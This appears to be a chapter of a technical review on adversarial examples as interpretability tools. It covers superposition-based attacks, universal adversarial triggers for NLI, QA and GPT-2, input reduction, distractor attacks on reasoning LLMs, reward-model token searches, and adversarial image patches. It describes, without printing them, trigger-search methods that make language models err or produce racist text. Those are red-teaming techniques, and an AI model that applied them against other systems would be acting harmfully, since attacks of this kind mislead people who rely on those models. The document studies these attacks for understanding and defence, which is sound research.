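A stronger test is to predict the perturbation itself from the arrangement of the features. Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, did this for a small linear classifier. Its input lists evidence for k classes, and the correct class is the one with the most evidence, so the researchers could recompute the right answer after every attack. The network compresses the input into m numbers, h = Wₑx, and scores class c as w_c·h. The perturbation of a given L2 length that most raises the score of target class t relative to source class s is proportional to

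Wₑᵀ(w_t − w_s)

The trained models stored the evidence for each class in a direction close to the one they used to read it out. The best attack therefore changes the evidence for each class c roughly in proportion to w_c·(w_t − w_s). The table applies this to an attack from A to B on the pentagon. The second model uses the same five directions but places the classes around the circle in the order A, C, E, B, D.

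| Evidence for class | Best attack on the first model | Best attack on the second model |
|---|---|---|
| A (source) | −0.69 | −1.81 |
| B (target) | +0.69 | +1.81 |
| C | +1.12 | −1.12 |
| D | 0 | 0 |
| E | −1.12 | +1.12 |

In the first model, the perturbation changes C and E the most, although neither is the source or the target. These two changes make up 72% of the perturbation's squared length. If the five directions were at right angles, the best attack would change only A and B.

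Multiplying the two columns row by row and adding the results gives the effect of the first model's attack on the second. The changes to A and B raise B's score relative to A's by 2.5, and the changes to C and E lower it by 2.5, so the attack has no effect. The same attack raises B's relative score by 3.45 in the first model. But rotating the whole pentagon changes none of the dot products, so two models that differ only by a rotation have the same best attacks.

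The perturbations that PGD found closely matched the formula, with cosine similarity ranging from 0.97 for 6 classes in 2 dimensions to 0.92 for 90 classes in 30 dimensions. This agreement is weaker evidence for the superposition explanation than it looks. In a linear model, the formula is the gradient of the difference between the two scores, so a gradient search should find that direction with or without superposition.

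In a control where m equalled k, the network learned directions at right angles to each other, and none of 1,000 attacks changed the model's answer without also changing the correct one. When Stevinson and colleagues forced one class to stay at right angles to the others, attacks between the remaining classes did not change the evidence for that class. Accuracy under attack was 87.2% with ten classes in five dimensions but 11.1% with eight classes in two, so the number of classes can't be the main cause of the vulnerability.

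Correlations in the data influence which arrangement a model learns. Two features that often occur together cause frequent errors if they interfere, so training tends to separate them. Elhage and colleagues found that their toy models stored correlated features at right angles where there was room and side by side where there wasn't, and stored features that never occurred together in opposite directions. Stevinson and colleagues trained models from different random starting weights on three kinds of data. With independent features, the models learned different arrangements, and 5% of attacks transferred between models. When features came in correlated pairs, 33% transferred. When each class tended to occur with its neighbours in a fixed circular order, the models learned nearly the same arrangement and 98% transferred.

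They then tested vision transformers, a common type of image network, with a narrow layer inserted just before the class scores. For each successful attack, they measured how strongly the perturbation pushed towards every class, and compared this with the dot products between the class directions. They left out the source and target classes, which would have matched trivially. On CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, the correlation was 0.89 when the narrow layer had 2 dimensions and 0.16 when it had 10. Part of the high correlation at 2 dimensions is unavoidable, because every class's gradient is then a mixture of the same two patterns. The effect also appeared without a narrow layer. Stronger weight decay, a common training penalty on large weights, reduced the number of dimensions the network used from 29 to 6, and the correlation rose from 0.14 to 0.79.

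These networks also show the limits of the explanation. Widening the narrow layer from 2 to 10 dimensions cut the average overlap between class directions from 0.61 to 0.12 and raised clean accuracy from 57.6% to 89.1%, but accuracy under attack rose only from 11.5% to 13.8%. Stevinson and colleagues use this result to argue that the vulnerability isn't a general effect of low capacity. The result also shows that removing most of the overlap in the last layer barely helped, so the attacks must have worked some other way, perhaps through overlap in earlier layers or through something other than superposition.

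This is why they call superposition sufficient for adversarial vulnerability but not necessary. An attack exploits whichever weakness needs the smallest change, which may be interference in one network and something else in another. For example, the two-measurement classifier in the previous section is easy to attack even though it doesn't need to store more features than it has dimensions.

### Why adversarial training removes features

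In *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, Elimadi (2026) proposes that adversarial training reduces superposition by making a model abandon its non-robust features, which leaves it fewer features to store.

Elimadi used the toy model with 100 features and 20 dimensions, and counted a feature as dropped if the length of its column in W fell below 0.01. At four sparsity levels between 0.78 and 0.90, adversarially trained models dropped more features than ordinary ones. To find out which ones, Elimadi made a dataset with 30 "robust" features, multiplied by 6.0, and 70 "non-robust" features, multiplied by 0.2. The adversarially trained models dropped exactly the 70 non-robust features at every sparsity level, while the ordinary models dropped none at the two highest levels.

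The match is perfect, but the setup makes it likely. The attack's length was a tenth of the average input's, or roughly 0.9 at the highest sparsity. No non-robust feature could exceed 0.2, so the attack could overwhelm any of them, and ignoring one added at most 0.04 to the squared error. The model also reconstructs values rather than predicting labels, so "non-robust" just means "small" here, as Elimadi partly acknowledges by calling the dataset an approximation. Elimadi also chose the range of sparsity levels because adversarial training consistently had an effect there.

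The experiment shows how the two explanations could fit together. Non-robust features are useful but fragile patterns in the data, and superposition is a way for a network to store such patterns. Ordinary training may keep many weak but useful features, and packing them into the same layer would then create interference that an attack can exploit. Nobody has yet traced these steps in a network trained on photographs.

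### Telling interference from evidence for the target class

In the attack from A to B on the pentagon, adding C raises B's score. This doesn't show that the model learned that C predicts B, because the two may just have ended up next to each other. On ordinary inputs, C's effect on B's score may rarely change the answer.

Transfer between models doesn't settle which it is, because models trained on the same data can arrive at the same arrangement, as the 98% transfer rate shows. A perturbation that works on several models may therefore exploit interference that they share.

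Retraining on perturbed images with random labels is a better test. Only 14% of the squared length of the A-to-B perturbation is added evidence for B, and only that part should help a new model recognise real examples of B. Models trained on Ilyas and colleagues' random-label set did far better than guessing, so PGD perturbations can't consist only of interference from unrelated features. Gorton and Lewis suggest that retraining works because attacks combine features useful in themselves, but a feature useful for recognising ships doesn't help a new model learn to recognise deer. The perturbations must therefore also contain some evidence for the target class.

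Retraining gives one result for a whole dataset. To test a single perturbation, a researcher could undo its effect on features unrelated to the target class, rerun the rest of the network and measure how far the target's score falls. A large fall would suggest that the perturbation worked mainly through interference, while a small one would suggest that it added evidence for the target. The researcher needs to know the features to do this. At the last layer, they can use the class directions, as in the vision transformer experiments, but in earlier layers the features have to be estimated, for example with an SAE.

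Stevinson and colleagues checked whether SAEs preserve an attack well enough for such work. They took images that a large vision transformer misclassified only after an attack, and replaced the activations at one layer with the SAE's reconstruction. Accuracy on the attacked images stayed at 1% to 2% at three of the four layers they tested and rose to 11% at the last, so the reconstructions kept most of what made the attacks work. This doesn't show that the individual SAE features match the ones the network uses. An SAE that splits or merges features could make interference look like evidence for the target, or make evidence for the target look like interference.

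## Trigger words and the shortcuts of reading models

A search over text produces words, unlike a PGD perturbation. A researcher can read the words, count how often each occurs with each label in the training data, and check whether the model has learned a shortcut, meaning a pattern that predicts the label without the understanding the task was meant to require.

In *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP*, Wallace, Feng and colleagues (2019) searched for universal triggers, fixed strings of tokens that produce the same output when added to almost any input. A trigger has to work on thousands of texts, so it is more likely than an ordinary adversarial example to reflect something general about the model.

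### One string for every text

Let a be the trigger, x a text from the dataset and t the label the search is aiming for. Writing a; x for the trigger followed by the text, the search solves

minimise E[L(a; x, t)] over all triggers a of a chosen length

where the average E runs over the texts. The limit on the search is the length of the trigger, and the original text stays as it was.

Words can't change by small steps, but a model converts each token into a list of numbers, called its embedding, and the loss has a gradient with respect to those numbers. If e is the embedding of the current trigger token, e′ that of a possible replacement and g the gradient of the average loss with respect to e, then swapping the tokens changes the loss by roughly

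(e′ − e)·g

Suppose embeddings have two numbers, the current token is at (0.2, 0.1) and g is (−3, 1). A replacement at (1.2, −0.4) gets a score of −3.5, and one at (−0.8, 0.1) gets +3, so the first looks much better. If the loss is now 2.5, though, it can't really fall by 3.5, because it can't go below zero. The formula treats the model as linear, and a swap is a big jump. Wallace and colleagues therefore used it only to draw up a shortlist, and chose from the shortlist by running the model:

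1. Fill the trigger with copies of "the" and put it in front of every text in a batch.
2. Compute g for each position in the trigger.
3. At the first position, score the whole vocabulary with the formula and keep the best k tokens.
4. Run the model with each of the k versions and keep the b triggers with the lowest actual loss.
5. Move to the next position, try k replacements in each of the b triggers, and again keep the best b.
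6. Repeat with new batches until the trigger stops improving.

Beam search keeps several candidates at once, and the beam size b is the number it keeps. It made little difference for classifiers but helped considerably for question answering, where the researchers used k = 20 and b = 5. They always measured success on examples that the search had not used.

### "Nobody" and the label "contradiction"

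Their clearest result came from the Stanford Natural Language Inference corpus (SNLI). Each example has two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and the model has to decide whether the premise supports the hypothesis (entailment), rules it out (contradiction) or does neither (neutral). As Proebsting and Poliak (2025) describe in *Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Text*, paid workers created SNLI by reading the caption of a photograph and writing three new captions, one definitely true, one possibly true and one definitely false. For a caption about two women hiking in the wilderness, one worker's false caption put them in a living room.

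Wallace and colleagues searched for a single word to put in front of the hypothesis. They used the gradients of two models, ESIM and DA, and tested the words on a third, DA-ELMo, which they had not used in the search. The table shows accuracy on examples grouped by correct label.

| Correct label | Added word | ESIM | DA | DA-ELMo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entailment | (no word) | 89.5% | 89.5% | 90.9% |
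| Entailment | nobody | 0.03% | 0.15% | 0.50% |
| Entailment | championship | 0.83% | 0.06% | 0.77% |
| Neutral | (no word) | 84.6% | 79.7% | 83.0% |
| Neutral | nobody | 0.53% | 8.5% | 13.6% |
| Contradiction | (no word) | 86.3% | 84.8% | 85.2% |
| Contradiction | joyously | 73.3% | 70.9% | 60.7% |

With "nobody" in front, DA labelled 99.4% of the entailment examples as contradictions. With "championship", it labelled 98.4% of them neutral.

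Workers who need a false caption in a hurry tend to reach for the same few words, and a model can learn those words instead of comparing the sentences. Patterns that come from how people built a dataset are called artefacts. To see whether the triggers were artefacts, Wallace and colleagues ranked every hypothesis word by its pointwise mutual information (PMI) with each label:

PMI(word, label) = log [ p(word, label) / (p(word)·p(label)) ]

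Pointwise mutual information (PMI) is zero if a word and a label are independent, and positive if they occur together more often than they would by chance. In the part of SNLI that Proebsting and Poliak analysed, "Nobody" occurs 592 times, 93% of them in contradictions. The three labels are about equally common, so the ratio is 0.93 divided by a third, or 2.8, and the PMI is its natural logarithm, 1.03. The maximum is log 3, about 1.10, and any word that occurs only once reaches it. To prevent this, Wallace and colleagues added 100 to every word-label count. With that change, the PMI of "Nobody" in the same data falls to about 0.78, and a word seen three times, always in contradictions, gets only 0.02.

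"Nobody" ranked first of all words for contradiction. The other nine contradiction triggers that the researchers list, including "sleeping", "cats" and "aliens", were all in the top 3%. For entailment, only five of ten triggers were in the top 5%, and triggers mostly failed to produce this label.

Wallace and colleagues then worked in reverse, taking the words with the highest PMI for contradiction, without any gradient search, and putting them in front of entailed hypotheses. DA's accuracy fell to 2.3% with "no", 1.5% with "tv" and 3.8% with "naked". These drops show that DA had learned to associate the words with contradiction, whereas word counts alone show only that a model could have learned this from the data.

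In *MINIMAL*, Singla, Parekh and colleagues (2021) also found the trigger "nobody", but they used only a trained model and no data. They first searched for artificial texts that the model assigned to each label with high confidence, then looked for triggers that worked on those texts. "Nobody" cut ESIM's accuracy on real entailment examples from 91% to 0.06%. When they used only artificial hypotheses, with no premises, the triggers they found ("monkeys", "zebras", "cats") worked about as well.

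A changed answer isn't always a mistake, because an added word can change the correct answer. "Nobody" in front of a sentence sounds like a denial of it, and "sad", another successful trigger, adds a detail that the premise doesn't support, which makes "neutral" a reasonable answer. The thesis *Machine Understanding of Scientific Language* (2025) reports the same problem in a model that checks factual claims. Eight of its 18 best triggers were negations such as "nothing" and "nobody". When the search also had to preserve the claim's meaning, triggers became harder to find and did less damage. For SNLI, "tv" is better evidence of a mistake than "nobody", because it doesn't deny the sentence and most people would take it for a typing error.

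### Shortcuts that a fixed word misses

PMI and trigger searches both favour extreme cases. Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021), in *Competency Problems*, looked for weaker ones with a standard test of proportions. If a word occurs n times and a share p of those occurrences have a given label, then

z = (p − 1/3) / √((1/3)(2/3)/n)

for a dataset with three equally common labels. Suppose one word occurs 50 times, 60% of them in contradictions, and another occurs 20,000 times, 36% of them in neutral examples. PMI ranks the first far higher, but its z is 4 and the second word's is 8. Allowing for the 28,000 words they tested, Gardner and colleagues needed a z of roughly 5, so only the second would count as an artefact. By this test SNLI has very many artefacts, including such ordinary words as "for" and "to" for neutral and "there" and "near" for entailment.

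To see whether a model had learned these cues, Gardner and colleagues gave it one word as the premise or the hypothesis and left the other sentence empty. For each label, they compared the 50 words with the highest z to the 50 with the lowest. The average probability of the label was higher for the high-z words, by 14.7 percentage points for entailment, 7.9 for neutral and 12.5 for contradiction. So single words can cue entailment too, though apparently too weakly to overturn a contradiction. Gardner and colleagues concede that one-word inputs are very unnatural, and a model may use the same words differently in a full sentence.

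They also argue that no single word in a test of language understanding should carry any information about the label, so they count even the link between "amazing" and positive film reviews as a spurious shortcut. This is reasonable if the aim is to measure understanding, but they accept that a company that only wants to sort reviews would be right to use the word.

Some shortcuts don't depend on particular words. A model may answer "entailment" whenever most of the hypothesis's words also appear in the premise, and Wallace and colleagues suspect that this is why their triggers almost never produced that answer. In the hikers example, the hypothesis "There are two women in the living room" has eight words, five of which occur in the premise "Two women are hiking in the wilderness", an overlap of 63%. Adding "wilderness" to the hypothesis raises the overlap to 67%, but if the premise shared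 the same five words and didn't contain "wilderness", the addition would lower it to 56%. A universal trigger is the same string for the whole dataset, so it can't be adapted to each premise. The search would need to optimise a rule instead, such as "copy three words from the premise".

Researchers have therefore had to test for overlap directly. *Does Training on Synthetic Data Make Models Less Robust?* (2025) does this with HANS, a set of sentence pairs that targets three such rules. A model following them assumes entailment when the hypothesis reuses the premise's words, copies a continuous stretch of the premise, or copies a complete grammatical part of it. "The lawyer thanked the judge" and "The judge thanked the lawyer" use the same words, but neither entails the other.

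*UNMASK* (2026) reports that BERT-base, a small language model from 2018, scored 84.6% on standard inference examples after training but only 9.5% on HANS pairs with overlapping words and no entailment. Training it to rely less on high-PMI words raised the second score to 40.1%. Discounting a wider set of features, including some that compare the two sentences, raised it to 54.3%. The difference between the two methods is uncertain, because the 54.3% is an average of three runs with a standard deviation of 18.9 points and the PMI method had only one run. The 9.5% result is more certain, and a search for trigger words would not have revealed it.

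### Question answering and text generation

In SQuAD, the second main test in Wallace and colleagues' study, a model reads a paragraph and a question and has to pick out the words in the paragraph that answer the question. The researchers chose a wrong answer for each type of question, such as "new york" for "where" questions, and searched for words to put around it. They placed the whole string, called the trigger, at the start of every paragraph. The trigger succeeded if the model returned exactly the chosen answer.

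The table gives success rates for attacks on the BiDAF model. The third column shows the best of 20 triggers made by surrounding the answer with words that often occur near answers to that type of question (high-PMI words).

| Question | Trigger from the search | Chosen answer alone | Best trigger from word counts | Searched trigger, question cut to one word |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who | 48.3% | 13.8% | 25.5% | 100% |
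| When | 44.0% | 28.6% | 29.1% | 100% |
| Where | 46.7% | 16.9% | 19.9% | 100% |
| Why | 31.6% | 0.6% | 0.0% | 96.0% |

Word counts explain much less here than they did for SNLI. "Because" is the word most associated with answers to "why" questions, and the "why" trigger contains it, but triggers made from word counts were far weaker than those found by search. Some of the triggers found by search also contain words that never occur near answers of that type in the data.

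The last column suggests a different explanation. Wallace and colleagues cut every question down to its question word, so that "When was the battle?" became "When?", and the triggers then worked nearly every time. They conclude that the model picks an answer of the right type, such as a date, from a promising context. As further support, when they replaced "new york" with "los angeles" and left the rest of the trigger alone, it succeeded 49.2% of the time.

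The 100% figure overstates the model's failure, because "When?" has no single right answer in a paragraph with several dates, and the planted date is as good as any. The comparison with the first column is more useful. With the full question, the model rejected the planted date more than half the time, so the other words in the question clearly influenced it. Type matching is therefore only part of what BiDAF learned.

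Parts of the triggers also seem to exploit BiDAF's particular weights. Removing any token made a trigger less effective against BiDAF, but removing some tokens could make it more effective against a model with different embeddings. The "where" trigger found using one BiDAF model worked on this second model 5.9% of the time, and the one found using two worked 30.7% of the time. A shortened version, little more than "new york" among repeated copies of "where", worked 51.3% of the time. Trimming a trigger on a second model may therefore be an easy way to separate what works across models from what only exploits the first model's weights.

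In the third main experiment, Wallace and colleagues attacked GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019. They searched for six tokens that would make it continue any text with statements similar to 30 racist sentences they had written. The trigger they found was gibberish that included the name of a group of people. It led to explicitly racist text in 63 of 100 samples, and in 58 of 100 from a version of GPT-2 about three times as large. The group's name alone led to such text in 2 of 100 samples. The trigger still worked when other groups' names replaced the original one.

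This shows that GPT-2 could produce such text with very little prompting, which was worth knowing, but it doesn't show why. The gibberish gave the researchers no pattern to look for in the training data, which also had no labels to count words against. The SNLI result was easy to explain because the trigger was one ordinary word and the dataset was small, labelled and open to inspection.

### Deleting words instead of adding them

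Attribution would seem to be the obvious way to find the words that a text model depends on. Feng, Wallace and colleagues (2018), in *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult*, tested it by deleting the words it ranked lowest. They define the importance of word i as the confidence that the model loses without it:

importance of word i = f(y | x) − f(y | x without word i)

where f(y | x) is the probability the model gives to its original answer y. To save time they approximated this with gradient times input, summed over the numbers in the word's embedding. The trigger search uses nearly the same calculation, but with the difference between a candidate's embedding and the current one, so it can also score a word like "nobody" that the sentence doesn't contain.

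Input reduction removes the word with the lowest importance score, recomputes the scores and repeats for as long as the model's answer stays the same. It shortened SNLI hypotheses to 1.5 words on average and SQuAD questions to 2.3. The remaining words should be the ones that matter if the scores are a good guide, but they can be uninformative. When asked what Tesla spent Astor's money on, the model answered correctly with a confidence of 0.78, and it gave the same answer with a confidence of 0.91 when only the word "did" remained.

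People did much worse on the remnants. Their score on SQuAD fell from 80.6 to 31.7, and their accuracy on entailment examples fell from 76.4% to 27.7%. Their accuracy on contradictions fell less, from 76.2% to 60.6%, so some of those remnants probably still held useful information. When people compared the remnants with versions that had words deleted at random, they showed little preference for either.

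In another example, "Where did the Broncos practice for the Super Bowl?", the model ranked "Broncos" as the least important word, although the paragraph describes two teams. A map of word importance in the original question would have revealed this error by leaving "Broncos" unmarked. Such a map can't show errors that appear only after several deletions, because the scores change as words are removed. In one question, "advertisement" was the most important word at the second step and the least important at the third.

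Feng and colleagues mainly blame overconfidence, since nothing in ordinary training teaches a model to be unsure about fragments. They trained the models further to give uncertain answers on the remnants. Accuracy on normal examples hardly changed, while the shortest SQuAD questions that kept the answer grew from 2.3 words to 5.0. Training on randomly shortened inputs had no such effect. The SNLI remnants grew only from 1.5 words to 2.2, which is short enough that the model could still be relying on one-word artefacts. A model of a different design also gave the same answer to 81.3% of the SNLI remnants. Shared artefacts would explain this, but two overconfident models might also fail in the same way.

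### Fluent triggers and newer models

Several later studies have looked for triggers that read like normal language, which are harder to notice but not always more informative. Wallace and colleagues banned sentiment words from their search on film reviews and found "zoning tapping fiennes", which cut accuracy on positive reviews from 86.2% to 29.1%. *Universal Adversarial Triggers* (Arockiaraj, Feng and colleagues, 2026) added a grammar filter and a fluency score. This produced phrases such as "irredeemably disgusting garbage" and cut accuracy on positive reviews to as low as 4%. But a person who read that phrase at the start of a review would also expect the review to be negative, so the model's answer reveals no shortcut. "Zoning tapping fiennes", though unreadable, at least shows that something other than sentiment words can change the result.

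In *Cats Confuse Reasoning LLM*, Rajeev, Ramamurthy and colleagues (2025) tried fluent triggers on models that reason step by step before answering. They used a language model to generate additions to maths problems, then tested these on DeepSeek V3, a cheaper relative of their target, DeepSeek R1. Of 574 altered problems that V3 got wrong, R1 also got about 114 wrong. When the researchers checked these by hand, only 60% still had their original meaning. From the results, they picked three additions that could follow any problem: advice about saving money, the remark that cats sleep for most of their lives, and a question suggesting a wrong answer.

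They report that the three additions together tripled R1's error rate, from 1.5% to 4.5%, counting a problem as failed if any of the three led to a wrong answer. If 1.5% is the error rate for a single try, three independent tries with no trigger would produce at least one error 4.4% of the time. The separate figures are a better guide. The advice multiplied errors by 1.7, the remark about cats by 1.0 and the suggested answer by 2.0. So the remark about cats, which gave the paper its title, had no measurable effect on R1's accuracy in this test. The suggested answer may well have had an effect, and it is the easiest to explain, since the model could be treating the number as a hint. No one has traced this effect to the training data, as Wallace and colleagues did with the trigger word "nobody".

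*Lost in the Noise* (2026) looked for signs of such distraction inside reasoning models, using simple arithmetic problems with irrelevant sentences added. The models attended much more strongly to the irrelevant words when they answered wrongly than when they answered correctly. (Attention is the mechanism by which a model draws on earlier tokens.) This fits the idea that the extra text misleads the models, but a model that is already confused might also attend to the wrong places. Removing that attention and rerunning the model would help distinguish between these explanations.

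A search needs no gradient when the space is small enough to try every option. *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (Christian, Kirk and colleagues, 2025) reports such a search on ten reward models, which score answers as a stand-in for human preferences when developers train a language model. The researchers tried every possible one-token answer to a question asking for the greatest thing ever, from vocabularies of roughly 128,000 to 256,000 tokens. The models overvalued common tokens and gave low scores to the names of some social groups. Even models from the same developer ranked tokens quite differently. Because the search was exhaustive, it certainly found the best and worst tokens for that question. However, the models were sensitive to wording, so rephrasing the question could change the ranking.

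Language models seem to make dataset artefacts worse. Proebsting and Poliak had GPT-4, Llama 2 and Mistral write new versions of SNLI's hypotheses, using the instructions that SNLI's workers had received. A classifier that saw only the hypotheses, without the captions they were meant to be compared with, reached 72% on SNLI and between 86% and 96% on the machine-written versions. The phrase "swimming in a pool" appears more than 10,000 times in GPT-4's version, mostly to contradict captions about people doing something else. Proebsting and Poliak deliberately left out the filtering that most such datasets receive.

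It is harder to say whether large language models still depend on overlap, because most of the evidence is correlational. *Metaphor and Large Language Models* (2025) found that models did better at inference from metaphors when the two sentences shared more of their text, but also when the sentences were shorter, so the overlap may not be the cause. *JustLogic* (2025), a test of deduction, also has a shortcut, because the answer is always "uncertain" when a statement doesn't occur in the paragraph. A simple program that uses this rule and looks for negations scores 71.8%. When the researchers rescored the models on questions where the rule doesn't help, the weaker models' scores fell a lot, while the score of the strongest, GPT-5.5, fell very little. Its lead over Llama 3 70B grew from 24.2 to 34.1 points. The weaker models may have been using the shortcut, or they may find the remaining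 questions harder. Rewriting the "uncertain" questions so that their statements do occur in the paragraph would separate these two explanations.

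## Synthetic image patches checked with natural photographs

Researchers can read a trigger word, but a PGD perturbation looks like noise even when its contrast is raised. Visible attacks can also be hard to describe. An adversarial patch is a small square that covers part of a picture and can show anything. When Casper and colleagues optimised the pixels of a patch to make a classifier label bees as flies, they got a busy, fine-grained texture with no recognisable object in it. They got describable patches only when the search varied something other than the pixels.

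### Searching inside an image generator

An image generator is a network that turns a list of numbers into a picture. Casper and colleagues used BigGAN, which produces pictures like those in ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. A change δ to the activations in one of its inner layers passes through the remaining layers and comes out as a change in shapes, colours and textures, not in isolated pixels. The search adjusts δ to solve

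minimise E[L(A(x, p, l, τ), t)] + R(p)

Here p is the patch the generator produces, and A is the photograph x with p pasted in at position l, under a random transformation τ. L is the attacked classifier's loss towards the target class t, and E is the average over photographs, positions and transformations. The classifier was a ResNet50, a common image network, and the patch covered a sixteenth of the photograph.

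The averaging helps with interpretation as well as attack. A patch optimised on one photograph could exploit some detail of that photograph, and a patch in a fixed position could depend on lining up with the bee's wing. The transformations, which include blur, noise, colour changes and rotation, tend to destroy fine patterns that only work pixel by pixel. A patch that works across all these variations is more likely to rely on a feature large and simple enough to name.

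The second part of the loss, R, makes the patch easier to describe:

R(p) = λ1·TV(p) + λ2·F(p) + λ3·H(p) − λ4·L′(p, t)

The λ values set how much each term counts.

| Term | What it measures | Effect on the patch |
|---|---|---|
| TV, total variation | Differences between neighbouring pixels | Smoother, with less fine texture |
| F | How fake the patch looks to a discriminator, a network trained to tell generated pictures from real ones | More realistic |
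| H, entropy | How undecided a second classifier is about the patch | Looks like one definite thing |
| L′ | The second classifier's loss towards the target class | Looks like something other than the target |

A row of pixels with values 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1 has a total variation of 5, while 0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 1 has a total variation of 1. The minus sign in front of L′ rewards a high loss, so the search favours patches that the second classifier rates as unlikely to be a fly. Without this term, the search could produce an image of a fly, which would show only that the network recognises flies. Casper and colleagues used adversarially trained classifiers for the last two terms because these gave patches easier to interpret.

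The disguise is often imperfect. One patch aimed at "pufferfish" looked like a crane to people, and the network classified it as one, but its colours and markings also resembled a pufferfish's. Casper and colleagues suspect that the crane fades when the patch shrinks to its size in the attack, and that the pufferfish colouring then causes the misclassification.

### Pixel patches and real pictures of the target

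Casper and colleagues compared seven versions of the search to see what the generator and each term contributed. They used random target classes and photographs of any class, and for each version they collected 250 patches that the network did not label as the target when they were shown alone. Patches optimised directly in pixels raised confidence in the target the least. They also contained finer patterns and less coherent objects, even though the search started them from a generator's output and penalised total variation.

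Natural photographs did far worse than any of the synthetic patches. Shrinking a photograph of the target class to patch size and pasting it in gave an average confidence in the target of 0.24%, and pasting in a piece cut from the centre of such a photograph gave 0.18%. Guessing evenly over 1,000 classes would give 0.1%. A synthetic patch can therefore raise the network's confidence in "fly" much more than a small photograph of a fly does. This makes the patch effective as an attack but slightly doubtful as an explanation, because whatever makes it so strong may be missing from every real photograph.

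This comparison measured how strong and how well disguised the patches were, but only indirectly measured whether a person could describe them. Casper and colleagues used another classifier's confidence in its label for the patch as a stand-in for human judgement. By that measure, the version without the discriminator did about as well as the full one.

The patches still had some effect in the physical world. Casper and colleagues printed the ten strongest of 100 disguised patches and photographed each beside nine objects, including a banana and a toaster. Confidence in the target class averaged 31%, a drop of less than half from its digital level, but it varied widely between photographs.

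### From coloured circles to a traffic light

For the bee test, the photographs x showed bees and the target t was "fly". Casper and colleagues switched off the three disguise terms and kept only total variation. This search produced the coloured circles that led them to paste in a traffic light. On the picture they feature, the traffic light changed the network's output from 55% "bee" to 97% "fly".

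The paper presents four tests of this kind. In one, the patches that made the network classify Indian elephants as African ones contained a lot of blue, and pasting in a blue object had the same effect. Another test searched for patches that made the network classify traffic lights as flies, and these looked different from the patches that worked on bees. The search therefore finds what makes the network classify a *bee* as a fly, which may differ from what it associates with flies in general. The natural examples for the traffic light test failed, according to a later count in *Diagnostics for Deep Neural Networks with Automated Copy/Paste Attacks* (Casper, Hariharan and Hadfield-Menell, 2022), which leaves three successes out of four.

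Even the three successes are hard to quantify. For each, the researchers tried up to ten natural patches, pasted them into 50 photographs of the source class, and showed the six photographs where the network's confidence in the target class rose most. A patch that worked on only six of the 50 bee photographs (12%) could therefore have produced all six examples. The featured bee photograph was also an easy case, because the network's confidence that it showed a bee was only 55% before the patch was added.

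Copy/paste tests are older than this search. In *Compositional Explanations of Neurons*, Mu and Andreas (2020) described neurons by logical combinations of concepts and used the descriptions to design copy/paste images. A year earlier, Shan Carter and colleagues had used feature visualisation, which optimises a picture from scratch until a neuron or an output responds strongly. They compared the features that a network assigned to two classes and pasted in objects that showed the difference.

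Casper and colleagues tried a version of Carter's approach on their own class pairs, generating pictures that the network scored highly as each class. They found little resembling a traffic light in the "fly" pictures, and no more blue in the African elephant pictures than in the Indian ones. They compared the pictures by eye, on only four pairs, and had invented the rival method themselves. Still, there is good reason to expect this result, because bees and flies share most of their features, so a picture of everything that suggests "fly" is a poor guide to the few that separate them.

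### SNAFUE

In the bee test, a person had to look at the patches, name a pattern and find a photograph to match. The 2022 paper automates the last part. Its method, Search for Natural Adversarial Features Using Embeddings (SNAFUE), skips the description and looks for photographs that the network itself treats as similar to the synthetic patches:

1. Make 30 synthetic patches for a source class and a target class, and keep the ten strongest.
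2. Run them through the attacked network and record the activations in the last layer before the output.
3. Do the same for 265,457 natural images. This list serves for every later attack.
4. Compare the two sets by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists of activations point in the same direction. Activations that vary a lot among the synthetic patches get less weight.
5. Take the 300 most similar natural images, leaving out any for which the network ranks the target among its top ten labels.
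6. Paste each one at random positions into 50 photographs of the source class, and keep the ten that raise confidence in the target most.

The weight in step 4 is 1 minus the ratio of the standard deviation to the mean, with a minimum of zero. An activation with a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 0.5 gets a weight of 0.75, and one with the same mean but a standard deviation above 2 is ignored.

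Casper and colleagues first used SNAFUE to repeat all nine successful copy/paste attacks on ImageNet networks that they knew of, including three from their own earlier work. It found photographs that worked for all nine, and in most cases their features were similar to those in the original attacks. They ran it on a ResNet18, a smaller network than the ResNet50 in the bee test, so the associations they had found earlier do not seem to be specific to one set of weights.

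They then ran 5,000 attacks, pairing each ImageNet class with the five classes the network most often confused it with. They ran another 100 from clothing to traffic objects, such as from "apron" to "fire engine". The table counts a patch as working if it succeeded on at least half of the source photographs, after subtracting those the network already gave the target label.

| Patches | Share that worked |
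|---|---|
| SNAFUE, classes that the network confuses | 6.9% of 50,000 |
| Control: pieces of target-class photographs, screened the same way | 10.4% |
| SNAFUE, clothing to traffic objects | 0.1% of 1,000 |

The control did much better than the pasted target pictures in the earlier study, but its patches covered 15% of the picture instead of 6%, the classes were similar, and screening had removed the weak patches. SNAFUE's images came fairly close to the control, although step 5 had excluded most pictures of the target. A control with random photographs would be more useful, since it would show how much of the success comes from the synthetic patches and how much from trying 300 images and keeping ten. Some evidence suggests that screening accounts for a good part of the success. On 100 random class pairs, results improved as SNAFUE screened more natural images, but stayed about the same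 with anywhere from 4 to 64 synthetic patches.

Pasting in photographs of cats made the network classify envelopes as cartons, and photographs of young children made it classify bicycles built for two as tricycles. Casper and colleagues attribute these errors to the dataset, where cats presumably sit in cartons and children ride tricycles. Black and white birds pushed the network towards "killer whale", and red or orange cars pushed it towards "fiddler crab". They attribute these errors to the way the network represents images, an explanation close to the interference between overlapping features described earlier. Pasting alone can't separate the two causes, but counting how often cats and cartons appear together in the training photographs would help.

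A person still has to work out what the ten images have in common, and this isn't always possible. The images for one attack between two dog breeds contained various mixtures of brown animals, noses, blue backgrounds and green grass, any of which might have made the attack work. In other attacks, the images simply resembled the target class. Photographs of African elephants, for example, passed the filter and made the model mistake hippopotamuses for Indian elephants. SNAFUE also misses some triggers. In *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, Casper, Li and colleagues (2023) put four planted triggers among the candidate images, and only two reached the final ten for their attacks. SNAFUE was still among the best methods in that study's wider test on planted trojans.

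### Other reasons a pasted photograph might work

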